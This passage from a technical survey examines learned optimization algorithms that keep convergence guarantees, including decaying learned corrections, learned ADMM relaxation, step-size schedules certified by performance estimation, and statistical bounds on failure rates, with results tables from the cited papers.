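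Song and colleagues also question whether the earlier theory describes trained networks. They trained a LISTA variant from Chen and colleagues and Math-L2O on ten problems for 400 epochs. Both learned poorly at low learning rates, and at high ones training became unstable, with numerical overflow in some runs. They also counted how often the trained LISTA variant violated the conditions for its linear convergence rate, and found frequent violations, especially in the early layers when all layers shared one matrix. The count is hard to interpret because the paper prints one condition as requiring the crosstalk to exceed 1, while the original proof needs it to be small. The other condition requires every output to have the same signs as the solution, while the original proof only rules out false entries.

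## Adding a learned correction that must shrink over time

Song and colleagues' sigmoid keeps a learned rule safe whatever the network computes, but the network can choose only the step sizes. Control theory suggests a less restrictive way to get the same kind of safety. Once engineers have one controller that keeps a system stable, they can use the Youla parametrization to describe the other stabilizing controllers as that controller plus a stable add-on. They can then search freely among the add-ons, because none of them can make the system unstable. In optimization, the first controller corresponds to an algorithm with a convergence proof, and the add-on is a learned correction that must shrink toward zero over time.

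### Gradient descent with a finite budget

Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, apply the idea to gradient descent on L-smooth functions that are bounded below but need not be convex:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − h∇f(xₜ) + vₜ

Here h is below 1/L and vₜ is the learned correction. The only restriction on vₜ is that the sum of its squared lengths, ‖v₀‖² + ‖v₁‖² + …, is finite. The gradient then tends to zero, however bad the network's corrections are.

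The proof extends the usual descent argument. A slightly tidied version gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (h/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + ‖vₜ‖²/(2h)

so one correction can raise the loss by at most ‖vₜ‖²/(2h). Adding this up over N steps gives

‖∇f(x₀)‖² + … + ‖∇f(x_{N−1})‖² ≤ (2/h)(f(x₀) − f_inf) + (1/h²)(‖v₀‖² + … + ‖v_{N−1}‖²)

where f_inf is a lower bound on the loss. The right-hand side stays finite as N grows, so the gradients must tend to zero. The smallest gradient norm still falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/√N, as for plain gradient descent, but the constant is larger.

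The iterates need not converge, as with the loss guard on non-convex losses. On a constant function, for example, corrections of length 1/t satisfy the condition because their squares have a finite sum, but they can move the iterate arbitrarily far from its starting point.

Martin and Furieri also prove a converse. If an algorithm's steps uₜ and gradients both have finite sums of squares, then so do the corrections vₜ = uₜ + h∇f(xₜ), and adding these corrections to gradient descent reproduces the algorithm exactly. Restricting the search to this form therefore excludes no algorithm that converges in this sense. In their theorem, the corrections depend only on the starting point, but the corrections in the proof also depend on f. A single network therefore needs information about the function, such as its gradients, to reproduce a good algorithm on many functions.

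In practice, one network computes the direction of the correction from the points, gradients and losses so far, and a second sets its length. The second is a recurrent network of a type that is stable for any parameter values, so its outputs have a finite sum of squares. Ordinary meta-training can adjust both networks without constraints.

A second theorem covers mini-batches taken in a fixed order, with one step size for each pass through the data. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the version that Martin and Furieri train, each correction is at most a constant times the square of the current step size. The gradient of the full loss then tends to zero, provided no batch gradient is larger than a fixed multiple of the full gradient plus a constant.

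They meta-trained this optimizer on 50-step runs of a one-layer classifier for MNIST digits with tanh activations. They then tested it with other activations and a different distribution of starting weights. These are the average test accuracies after 20 steps, in percent.

| Optimizer | tanh | sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step plus learned correction | 87.0 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| LSTM with no restriction | 82.2 | 83.3 | 88.3 |
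| Best classical optimizer | 79.7 (Nesterov) | 81.1 (Nesterov) | 61.1 (RMSprop) |

The classical optimizers had caught up after 300 steps. The unrestricted LSTM was competitive on accuracy, but its steps did not shrink and the classifier's weights eventually diverged, which never happened with the restricted optimizer. The ReLU result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees, since the theorem assumes a smooth loss and a ReLU classifier's loss has kinks. The advantage did not carry over to other image datasets.

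### Keeping a linear rate

Even if the squared corrections have a finite sum, a network could still make a large correction at step one million, so this condition does not bound the error at a given step. In *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025) tie the size of each correction to the step number and obtain linear convergence.

They start from a baseline that already converges linearly, with an error of at most p(t)γᵗ times the starting distance after t steps, where p is a polynomial. In the simplest case every step shrinks the distance by at least the factor γ. Their first theorem then allows any correction with

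‖vₜ‖ ≤ q(t)γᵗ

for some polynomial q. The corrected algorithm still converges linearly with the same factor γ, and only the polynomial in front grows by one degree.

The proof tracks the distance dₜ to the solution set, which satisfies dₜ₊₁ ≤ γdₜ + ‖vₜ‖. The baseline shrinks the effect of each correction by a factor of γ at every later step. By step t, t corrections have accumulated, and the one made at each step s contributes at most q(s)γᵗ⁻¹ to the distance.

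A one-dimensional example shows how much room this leaves. Let

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + vₜ, with |vₜ| ≤ 0.9ᵗ and x₀ = 1.

The solution is 0, and the error is at most 0.9ᵗ + t × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. A network that always sets vₜ = 0.9ᵗ reaches this bound.

| Step | Error without corrections | Largest error with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| 35 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

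The worst allowed network raises the error to more than four times its starting value, and the error doesn't fall back to the starting value until step 35. The best one outputs v₀ = −0.9 and reaches the solution in one step. The guarantee ensures eventual convergence but allows the error to grow at first.

The bad start can be much worse than this, because the theorem allows any polynomial factor. With corrections 1,000 times larger, the bound is about 3,900 at step 10, 3 at step 100, and below 0.001 by step 200. The rate is fixed, but training sets the coefficients, which affect how many steps are needed for a given accuracy. The bound also no longer scales with the starting distance, since a correction can push a run off the solution even if it began there.

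### Why the form leaves nothing out

The second theorem in Martin and colleagues is the converse. It assumes that the baseline step T shrinks the distance at every step and is Lipschitz, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, every *regular* algorithm that converges linearly with factor γ to the same solutions equals the baseline plus a correction that decays like γᵗ, up to a polynomial factor.

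Let y₀, y₁, … be the points of such an algorithm. The required correction is

vₜ = yₜ₊₁ − T(yₜ) = (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ) − (T(yₜ) − yₜ).

With this choice, the corrected baseline visits the same points as the algorithm. The first bracket is the algorithm's step, which decays like γᵗ by the definition of "regular". The second bracket is at most a constant times the distance from yₜ to the solutions, because T is Lipschitz and leaves solutions fixed. That distance also decays like γᵗ, by assumption.

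The definition excludes algorithms that keep moving among solutions. For example, every point is a solution on a constant function, so the rule that sends x to −x has converged from the start. Its steps never shrink, however, so a correction that shrinks over time could not reproduce it.

Math-L2O also has a bias term that must vanish, but there the form is only necessary for convergence, while here it is also sufficient. The completeness theorem shows that the set contains every faster regular algorithm, including Nesterov's method when gradient descent is the baseline, but it does not show that training will find one. The guaranteed rate is still the baseline's, whatever algorithm training finds.

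The choice of baseline therefore matters. One corollary applies to gradient descent on functions that may be non-convex, provided that

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖²

where x* is the minimizer nearest to x. With a step size of μ/L², γ is √(1 − μ²/L²). (Martin and colleagues print the condition with μ/2 in place of μ, which is slightly too weak for this rate.) If L/μ is 10, γ is 0.995. For a strongly convex function with the same L/μ, Chewi's bound for a step size of 1/L gives 0.949, so a designer who knows that the function is strongly convex should start from that.

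Another corollary covers minimization subject to linear constraints. The baseline takes a gradient step and projects the result back onto the allowed region, and the correction must also satisfy inequalities that keep the corrected point inside that region.

### Accelerated methods and the gap between corrections

Nesterov's method converges faster than gradient descent in the worst case, but the distance to the solution can grow for a few steps before it falls. The bound on this distance has the form Cγᵗ with C above 1. After a correction, the only available bound restarts from the new point and gains another factor of C. With a correction at every step, these factors would accumulate and the bound would grow.

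The first theorem handles this by spacing the corrections N steps apart, with N large enough that p(N)γᴺ is below 1, so the baseline has time to make up for the factor. The guaranteed rate worsens from γ to γ times the N-th root of p(N). If p is the constant 10 and γ is 0.9, N must be at least 22.

| Steps between corrections | Guaranteed factor per step |
|---|---|
| 22 | 0.9993 |
| 44 | 0.948 |
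| 100 | 0.921 |
| never corrected | 0.9 |

Frequent corrections give the network more influence and weaken the guarantee. At N = 22, the guarantee is almost useless, since a tenfold reduction in error could take more than 3,000 steps.

For Nesterov's method on smooth strongly convex functions, the gap is probably unnecessary. A standard Lyapunov function for the method is f(x) − f* + (μ/2)‖z − x*‖², where z is a combination of the last two points. Each step multiplies this function by at most 1 − 1/√κ, from any state. A correction raises the function's square root by at most a constant times the correction's length, so the argument for baselines that shrink the distance at every step also applies to this square root. Correcting every step would then keep the rate √(1 − 1/√κ), the rate Martin and colleagues use for the uncorrected method.

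### The trained formula and two experiments

To turn the theorem into something trainable, Martin and colleagues write the correction as a product:

vₜ = (a₀ + a₁t + … + a_m tᵐ) · γ̄ᵗ · tanh(Dₜ)

The designer fixes the degree m and the decay factor γ̄, which lies between γ and 1. Training sets the nonnegative coefficients a₀, …, a_m and the weights of a two-layer LSTM, whose output Dₜ depends on the losses, gradients and points so far. The function tanh keeps each entry of Dₜ between −1 and 1, so the network controls the direction of the correction, but the correction's size cannot exceed the decaying factor in front.

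The first experiment solves systems of linear equations Ax = b by minimizing ‖Ax − b‖². The matrix A comes from a public collection, and AᵀA has a condition number of about 1.17 × 10⁸. Martin and colleagues added random noise to A and b to create 1,024 training problems and 256 test problems. They used Nesterov's method as the baseline and trained the correction on runs of 10,000 steps.

The trained correction began by moving the point *up* the gradient, which raised the loss at first but built up momentum sooner. The method made faster progress than Nesterov's method on the test problems, with the same long-run rate. Martin and colleagues plot the gain but do not state a speed-up factor. At the rate quoted above, Nesterov's method would need about 50,000 steps on the unperturbed matrix for each guaranteed tenfold reduction in error. A run of 10,000 steps therefore falls in the early phase,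 where the theorem constrains the network least.

They also trained an LSTM without the decaying factor. Training was so unstable on this problem that they had to cut the runs from 10,000 steps to 30, and the resulting optimizer could diverge when run for longer, even on problems from the same distribution. The two optimizers differ in both restriction and training length, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. It does show that the restriction makes long training runs possible by keeping the loss finite.

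The second experiment is in model predictive control, where a controller plans several moves ahead, makes the first move, and then plans again. In this experiment, each plan covers 20 moves. The system has two state variables and one input, which must stay between −0.25 and 0.25. The baseline is projected gradient descent with a step size of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. Training covered 100 optimization steps from random initial states.

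After 100 steps both methods were close to the solution, but the learned method had a lower cost along the way. It had learned to push the input quickly to its limit when the best plan required that. Martin and colleagues then let the controller run for 30 moves, with its own actions determining the next states. These states no longer followed the training distribution, but the learned method still reduced the total cost significantly when there was time for only a few optimization steps per move.

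### Other things to restrict

Three papers from 2026 apply learning to other classical methods and restrict different quantities. Martin and Belgioioso add corrections to the Krasnosel'skii–Mann iteration. *Learning Over-Relaxation Policies for ADMM with Convergence Guarantees* (Lin, Goulart and Furieri) lets a network choose one parameter of ADMM. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues) replaces the solvers inside an alternating method with networks.

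| Method | What the network supplies | Restriction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Furieri | correction to a gradient step | squared lengths have a finite sum | gradient tends to zero |
| Martin and colleagues | correction to a linearly convergent method | length decays geometrically, up to a polynomial | linear convergence |
| Martin and Belgioioso | correction to an averaged step | lengths have a finite sum | distance to the solutions tends to zero |
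| Lin and colleagues | relaxation parameter | fixed range, and changes with a finite sum | constraint violation tends to zero and the objective to its optimum |
| Häusner and colleagues | whole solutions of subproblems | output clipped to a box | error bound that depends on the network's accuracy |

Martin and Belgioioso require the corrections to have a finite total length, which is stricter than a finite sum of squares, because an averaged operator does not have to shrink the distance to a solution by any fixed factor. If the operator leaves every point where it is, it never undoes a correction, and corrections of length 1/t in the same direction would move the point arbitrarily far. With a finite total length, the distance to any solution can grow only by a finite amount.

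This form leaves out some convergent algorithms, including one that produces the slow sequence x₀/t. When the operator sends every point to 0, reproducing that sequence requires corrections roughly proportional to 1/t, whose total length is infinite. Martin and Belgioioso show that a local version of completeness holds when, near a solution, the fixed-point residual is at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the solution set. Under this condition, if an algorithm's error and steps are both at most cρᵗ, corrections with a total length of at most 3c/(1 − ρ) reproduce it.

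The test problem was to project a point in three dimensions onto the intersection of a ball and a plane nearly tangent to it. The classical splitting method moves towards the intersection in tiny steps. With 32 training points and runs of 200 steps, the learned corrections made the iterates slide along the surface of the ball and reach modest accuracy after a few steps. The improvement held on average over 1,024 test points from the same distribution as the training points.

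Lin and colleagues restrict the network much more tightly. Each ADMM iteration computes a classical step, and the relaxation parameter sets how far to move along it. A value of 1 takes the exact step, and larger values overshoot it. OSQP, a widely used solver for quadratic programs (problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints), keeps this parameter at 1.6. It can adapt the penalty on violated constraints, but each change of penalty requires factorizing a large matrix again, while changing the relaxation parameter does not.

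Their theorem allows a separate relaxation value for each constraint. The values must stay within a fixed range strictly between 0 and 2, and their relative changes must have a finite sum. To satisfy the second condition, the program stops updating the values after 500 iterations. The stop is not needed with a fixed penalty and a single value for all constraints, because each step is then an averaged operator in the same norm and cannot move away from a solution, however the value changes. When separate values change, the norm in which the proof measures distance changes too, and the finite sum limits the total effect of these changes.

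The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and picks a value between 1.25 and 1.95 every ten iterations. Lin and colleagues trained it on small problems from five families and tested it on larger ones. They ran a separate control test in which only the initial state varied. The table gives mean running times in seconds for the single-value network. The adaptive-penalty times are for the version that Lin and colleagues selected for the fewest iterations.

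| Problems | OSQP, fixed penalty | With network | OSQP, adaptive penalty | With network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quadratic programs | 0.803 | 0.653 | 0.808 | 0.662 |
| Portfolio choice | 1.981 | 1.721 | 1.645 | 1.468 |
| LASSO | 1.972 | 1.667 | 3.644 | 3.847 |
| Support vector machines | 6.715 | 6.000 | 7.959 | 7.949 |
| Control | 7.350 | 6.043 | 1.518 | 1.551 |
| Control, varying initial state | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.169 | 0.168 |

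With a fixed penalty, the network cut running time by 11 to 19% on all six problem families. With an adaptive penalty, the gains largely disappeared on four of them. On both control problems, OSQP with its standard adaptive penalty was more than three times faster than the learned version with a fixed penalty. A narrow restriction makes the guarantee easy to keep but limits how much a network can help.

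Häusner and colleagues go to the other extreme. Their problems have two groups of variables, and the classical method minimizes over one group while holding the other fixed, then swaps. Each half-step can need a long inner computation, so they train a network to output an approximate answer instead. Let Δₖ be the amount by which the two answers at iteration k miss the true minima of their subproblems. If the objective is convex and grows at least quadratically away from its solutions, the gap after K iterations is at most

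ρᴷΦ₀ + C(ρᴷ⁻¹Δ₁ + ρᴷ⁻²Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)

where Φ₀ measures the initial error, C is a constant and ρ is below 1. Early errors fade, as in the worked example, so the networks can be crude at first.

The method converges if the errors tend to zero, but its design does not ensure that they do. If the errors only stay below some level, the bound guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution. Häusner and colleagues add a PAC-Bayes bound, a statistical guarantee for new problems from the training distribution, but they estimate that its limit on the optimality gap is vacuous in both of their experiments.

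The freedom does make the method faster. In reconstructing images from low-dose CT scans, the learned method reached a relative gap of 0.043 in 1.1 seconds, while the same method with a classical inner solver needed about 14 seconds. After further joint training of all the networks, the learned method reached 0.033 in 0.54 seconds, compared with about 16 seconds for the classical solver.

The other experiment, which recovers a low-rank matrix from partial and corrupted entries, shows the effect of the missing restriction. Häusner and colleagues trained networks for eight iterations, and FISTA needed five times as long to match the result at that depth. When they reused the last network to run more iterations, the gap stopped falling after about 14 iterations. Two classical methods kept improving and overtook the learned one at iterations 20 and 29.

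## Learned step sizes with a computed worst-case bound

The learned corrections of Martin and colleagues preserve a convergence rate, but the error can first grow by a large factor. An engineer whose controller has time for only 30 steps needs a bound on the error after step 30. If training sets only a few numbers, such as one step size per iteration, a computer can calculate such a bound for the trained method.

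### The worst case as a convex program

The performance estimation problem is to find the function in a class, and the starting point within distance 1 of a solution, for which a given method does worst after N steps. *Acceleration Methods* traces this calculation to a 2014 paper by Drori and Teboulle.

The unknown is a whole function, but the method evaluates it at only a few points. The search can therefore run over lists of points xᵢ, gradients gᵢ and function values fᵢ, provided that some function in the class could have produced each list. For convex L-smooth functions, one exists exactly when every pair of points satisfies

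fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + ⟨gⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ⟩ + (1/(2L))‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

If the step sizes are fixed in advance, every point is a known combination of the starting point and the gradients. The conditions then depend only on the inner products of these vectors, and do so linearly, so maximizing the error after N steps is a semidefinite program. *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015) proves that the program's optimal value is the exact worst case when the function has at least N + 2 variables. The matrix of inner products has N + 2 rows, however many variables the function has.

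One step of gradient descent is small enough to solve by hand. Take functions with curvature between 1 and 10 and a start x at distance 1 from the solution x*. Let a = ⟨g, x − x*⟩ and b = ‖g‖², where g is the gradient at x. The conditions for this class reduce to b ≤ 11a − 10, and the geometry of inner products requires b ≥ a². After a step of size h, the squared distance to the solution is

1 − 2ha + h²b

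With h = 2/11, replacing b by its upper limit gives 81/121 for every a, so the step shrinks the distance to at most 9/11 of its previous value, which matches Chewi's bound. A bowl with curvature 1 everywhere (a = 1, b = 1) reaches this bound, and so does one with curvature 10 (a = 10, b = 100).

*Stochastic first-order methods* (2019) explains that any list that satisfies the conditions gives a function on which the method does badly, while any feasible point of the dual program gives a proof of an upper bound. Software automates both. In *PEPit* (Goujaud, Moucer and colleagues, 2022), users write a method almost as they would implement it, and the package builds the semidefinite program.

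### A good schedule can contain a bad step

The best constant step size for curvatures between 1 and 10 is 2/11, or about 0.182. Two such steps shrink the error to 0.67 of its starting value. A pair of unequal steps, 0.115 and 0.431, does better on quadratic functions. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the error in a direction of given curvature.

| Curvature | Step of 0.115 | Step of 0.431 | Both steps |
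|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.569 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | 0.37 | −1.37 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.15 | −3.31 | 0.50 |

The long step more than triples the error in the steepest direction, so repeating it would make the method diverge. But the short step has already removed 85% of that error, and the long step makes up for the short one's slow progress in the flat direction. Together they shrink the error to about 0.50 times its starting value in the worst case.

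On quadratics, the order of the steps doesn't change the final point. Starting from (10, 1) on the function ½(u² + 10v²), taking the long step first raises the loss from 55 to 71, and the short step then cuts it to 13.9. Two steps of the best constant size only reduce the loss to 24.6. A guard that compares losses after every step would reject the long step. Safe-L2O's trailing reference value allows some setbacks, but its test does not account for the next step.

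Young found the best schedules for quadratics in 1953. Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) point out in *Stepsize Hedging* that these schedules can fail on other functions. One example is a function of one variable with curvature 10 between −1 and 1 and curvature 1 outside. Starting from 3, the same pair of steps moves the point to 1.62 and then to −2.96. The next pair takes it to 2.98, and it keeps jumping between the two sides forever. The short step crosses a low-curvature region, so it doesn't offset the long step's overshoot in the high-curvature region.

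For all functions with curvature between 1 and 10, Altschuler's formula gives 0.138 and 0.265 as the best pair of step sizes. Their worst-case factor over the two steps is 0.63, compared with 0.67 for the best constant step size. This gain is smaller than on quadratics, but the long step still exceeds 2/L = 0.2, the limit for a constant step size. Starting from 3, the first pair of steps moves the point to −1.40 and the second pair moves it to −0.06.

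Longer schedules gain more. *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I* (2023) introduces the silver schedule, which repeats the split into short and long steps at every scale. It reduces the number of steps from roughly proportional to the condition number κ to roughly proportional to κ^0.79, while Nesterov's momentum method needs about κ^0.5. An analysis that requires progress at each step cannot prove this gain.

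Finding the best schedule by computer is much harder than checking one. *Numerical Design of Optimized First-Order Algorithms* (2025) notes that the search over step sizes is nonconvex. According to *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers have solved it numerically for gradient descent with up to 25 steps, using branch-and-bound, a search that discards regions that cannot contain the best schedule.

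### Learned steps followed by a constant phase

These schedules protect against the worst function in a class. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization*, instead learn a single schedule for a family of similar problems, such as the same recovery problem with new measurements each time.

A run has two phases. In the first, usually 50 steps, each step has its own learned step size, which has no upper limit. In the second, the step size stays constant at a learned value between 0 and 2/L. By the Krasnosel'skii–Mann theorem, the second phase converges from any starting point, so the run converges regardless of what happened in the first. The same design works for the solvers OSQP and SCS, whose learned settings include penalties and relaxation parameters.

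Training uses only ten problems with known solutions and minimizes the average squared distance to them, adjusting the step sizes one block at a time. For a single gradient step, the best step size is the sum of a over the training problems divided by the sum of b, with a and b as in the one-step example. On quadratics, formulas also give the best step sizes for two or three steps, and these are never equal.

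The next table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the geometric mean gap to the optimum over 1,000 test problems to 10⁻⁴. For the ridge regression problems, which are quadratic, Sambharya and Stellato computed the schedule from the known distribution and needed no training problems.

| Method | Ridge regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant step | 1,039 | 54,506 |
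| Silver schedule | 46 | 5,239 |
| Nesterov's method | 76 | 1,083 |
| Conjugate gradient | 19 | – |
| Learned schedule | 21 | 40 |

The learned schedules mix short steps with a few very long ones. On logistic regression, many steps are orders of magnitude longer than 2/L, so on an unfamiliar problem the gap to the optimum could grow very large before the constant phase began. Sambharya and Stellato therefore add a safeguard to the logistic regression and LASSO experiments. If the gap, estimated using the average optimal value of the training problems, grows more than tenfold in one step, the program switches to a safe step size for the rest of the run. This happened on 2 of the 1,000 LASSO test problems.

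The program switches at most once, so it computes at most one extra update. But it is still guaranteed only to converge eventually, except on a family of quadratics with a fixed matrix. For these, whatever the measurements, the error after K steps is at most the starting error times the largest value of |(1 − h₀λ)(1 − h₁λ)…| over the eigenvalues λ, where h₀, h₁ and so on are the step sizes.

### Training against the worst case

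Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, extend the bound to other convex problems and include it in training. Their method adds momentum to a classical step:

yₖ₊₁ = Tₖ(zₖ)
zₖ₊₁ = yₖ₊₁ + βₖ(yₖ₊₁ − yₖ)

Here Tₖ is the classical step with a learned step size or relaxation αₖ, and βₖ is a learned momentum value.

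| Base algorithm | Learned for each step | Learned once |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, proximal gradient descent | step size, momentum | nothing |
| ADMM | relaxation, momentum | one step parameter |
| OSQP | relaxation, momentum | three penalty settings |
| SCS | relaxation, momentum | three scaling settings |

A run of 40 steps has at most 83 learned numbers. The ADMM-based methods keep some settings constant so that every step applies the same nonexpansive operator, which the convex program requires. Keeping them constant also avoids refactorizing the solver's large matrix during a run.

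Let θ stand for all the learned numbers. The convex program computes a number γ(θ) such that, for every problem in the class,

error after K steps ≤ γ(θ) ‖z₀ − z*‖²

The error is the gap in function value, the squared distance to the solution or the squared fixed-point residual, depending on the algorithm. Training minimizes

(average loss over the training problems after K steps) + λ (max{γ(θ) − γ_target, 0})²

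The user chooses γ_target, and the penalty applies only when the computed bound exceeds it. Sambharya and colleagues set λ to 10. Each training step solves one semidefinite program, differentiates its value with respect to θ, and adjusts θ. After training, a final semidefinite program computes γ for the finished method. This γ ends up close to the target but not necessarily below it. Because the bound covers the whole run, it does not penalize a long step that a later step corrects for.

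The solver returns γ only to within its numerical accuracy. Altschuler and Parrilo describe Grimmer's technique for rounding such numerical solutions into exact certificates. Grimmer applied it to gradient descent schedules of up to 127 steps.

### What the bound costs in speed

Sambharya and colleagues trained on ten problems in each of five experiments and tested on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the steps needed to reach the stated accuracy, with γ in brackets. The classical method is Nesterov's in the first three rows, and OSQP and SCS with plain settings in the last two.

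| Experiment and accuracy | Classical | Learned, weaker bound | Learned, stronger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 10⁻⁴ | 484 (0.011) | 31 (∞) | 101 (0.219) |
| Sparse coding, 10⁻⁴ | 60 (0.010) | 22 (∞) | 29 (0.100) |
| Nonnegative least squares, 10⁻⁴ | 45 (3.06) | 18 (∞) | 36 (0.692) |
| Quadcopter control, 10⁻³ | 3,532 (0.071) | 26 (2.15) | 19 (0.099) |
| Robust Kalman filtering, 10⁻⁴ | 328 (0.071) | 31 (0.202) | 30 (0.060) |

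In the first three experiments, the bound adds 70, 7 and 18 steps. A looser target on logistic regression, which gave γ = 0.772, reduces the increase to 8 steps. On the quadcopter, the version with the stronger bound takes more steps to reach a rough accuracy of 0.1 (12 against 7) but fewer to reach 10⁻³. In every row, the learned method with the stronger bound is still faster than the classical one on typical problems.

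The learned method's worst-case bound is usually weaker than the classical method's. Its γ is 20 times as large as Nesterov's on logistic regression and 10 times as large on sparse coding. It is smaller on nonnegative least squares, where Nesterov's γ of 3.06 means the squared distance to the solution could triple in the worst case. The learned γ is also smaller for Kalman filtering, but the bound there measures distance in a norm that depends on the learned settings, so the two values are not strictly comparable.

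The infinite entries mean that the program returned no usable bound. For logistic regression the true worst case must be finite, because each gradient step can enlarge the error only by a limited factor. But the product of these factors can be extremely large after dozens of steps far longer than 2/L.

Sambharya and colleagues also tested sparse coding on signals with three times the variance of those in training. The learned schedules without a bound diverged, and their final gap was at least eight orders of magnitude larger than their initial gap. After 30 steps, the schedule with γ = 0.1 had a gap one-sixth that of Nesterov's method. All its step sizes were below 2/L, and all but two of its momentum values were below 1. Here, training against the worst case removed the very long steps, so the remaining gain came from momentum and better ordinary step sizes.

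Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, minimize the largest average loss over all problem distributions within a distance ε of the training sample. This becomes ordinary training as ε shrinks to zero and pure worst-case design as ε grows. In their experiments on logistic regression, LASSO and linear programs, the resulting methods did better under distribution shift than either extreme.

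Ranjan and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the computed loss bounds the true average loss if ε is large enough. But in their general bound, the required ε shrinks like N^(−1/q) for N training problems, where q is 89 for a 10-step method. Halving that part of ε would take about 2⁸⁹ times as many problems. They instead choose a smaller ε by cross-validation, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

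### What the certificate depends on

The bound of Sambharya and colleagues holds for every function in the stated class. In sparse coding, the matrix A is fixed and the measurements can be anything, so the bound still applied to the unfamiliar signals. It would not cover a new matrix with a larger L.

The bound is less secure for logistic regression. Sambharya and colleagues set L to the largest smoothness value among the ten training problems, so a new problem drawn in the same way has about a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. The theorem also assumes that a minimizer exists. Each problem is to separate 200 images of two digits using 784 pixel values, which a linear rule can almost certainly do without error. The logistic loss then has no minimizer, because it keeps falling as the weights grow.

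The certificate covers exactly K steps, after which the algorithm switches to the classical method. Sambharya and colleagues train with K at most 40 because the convex program grows with K. With K = 40 and a penalty term in the objective, their matrix of inner products has 86 rows, and the convex program has about 3,400 inequalities, one for each ordered pair of points and each of the two parts of the objective. With K = 10,000, the smooth part alone would need about 100 million inequalities.

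Like other worst-case bounds, this one can be pessimistic. It also covers every starting point at a given distance from the solution, although the method always starts from zero.

Neural-network training violates most of these assumptions. The loss is not convex. Its smoothness constant is generally unknown, and with ReLU activations it doesn't exist. Runs take thousands or millions of steps on noisy mini-batch gradients. When a network computes each update from the gradients, the points are no longer fixed combinations of the starting point and the gradients, so a semidefinite program of this form can no longer compute the worst case.

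## Probability bounds for problems drawn from one distribution

A worst-case certificate must cover functions that a user may never encounter. A statistical guarantee instead bounds how often the optimizer fails on new problems from the same distribution as the sampled ones. It requires no convexity and no particular update formula, because it is based on running the optimizer and counting the failures.

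### Counting failures

Suppose an engineer settles on an optimizer, then draws 1,000 problems independently from the same source as future problems and runs 40 steps on each. All 1,000 reach the required accuracy. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5% for r = 0.3%. The engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the optimizer has at most a 0.3% chance of failing on the next problem. The confidence is below 100% because the 1,000 test problems could have been unusually easy.

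Sambharya and Stellato (2025), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, use a version that also allows for observed failures. Let q be the observed failure rate on N problems and p the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(q‖p) ≤ log(2/δ)/N, where kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The function kl measures how far apart two failure rates are, and a computer finds the largest p that satisfies the inequality. With 1,000 problems and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.37% for no failures and 7.1% for 50 failures. The bound for no failures is slightly looser than the one from the exact count.

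A failure means that the error is still above a chosen tolerance after k steps. The error can be any measure that a program can evaluate. Sambharya and Stellato bound the failure rate instead of the average error because a learned optimizer may diverge, so its error has no upper limit, while a failure rate never exceeds 1. The bound limits how often the optimizer fails but not how badly. A rate of 0.3% still allows a failure every few seconds in a controller that solves 100 problems a second.

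Sambharya and Stellato first applied this bound to two classical solvers. They used OSQP to sharpen blurred images of handwritten letters and SCS to track a vehicle from noisy position readings (robust Kalman filtering). The table gives the number of steps needed for the stated share of problems to reach a fixed-point residual below 0.001.

| Problem and share solved | Observed | Bound from 100 problems | Bound from 1,000 problems | Worst-case estimate |
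|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring, 90% | 2,166 | 3,274 | 2,816 | 95,975 |
| Deblurring, 99% | 2,615 | none | 4,046 | 95,975 |
| Kalman filtering, 90% | 228 | 243 | 238 | 6.4 × 10⁹ |
| Kalman filtering, 99% | 233 | none | 247 | 6.4 × 10⁹ |

The statistical bounds are close to the observed values and far below the worst case. The worst-case values are estimated from general convergence rates, and Sambharya and Stellato note that a better rate may exist. They also tried the semidefinite programs used for learned step sizes. These took nearly an hour for 70 steps and gave a result within 6% of the theoretical rate.

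The entries are missing because each bound on a failure rate holds with probability 0.9999, and at that level 100 successes in a row only rule out failure rates above 9.4%. Even 1,000 successes only rule out rates above 0.99%, so each 99% entry in the fourth column is the step by which all 1,000 sample problems had reached the tolerance. Because the bound can never reach zero, Sambharya and Stellato use the better of the statistical and worst-case bounds for a classical method with a proof.

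### From one optimizer to a distribution over optimizers

The count is valid only if the engineer chose the optimizer before seeing the problems. If she trains 1,000 optimizers and keeps the one with the fewest failures on the same sample, its low count may be due to luck. She can correct for this by dividing δ equally among the candidates, so that all 1,000 bounds hold at once. This raises the bound for an optimizer with no failures from 0.37% to 1.05%.

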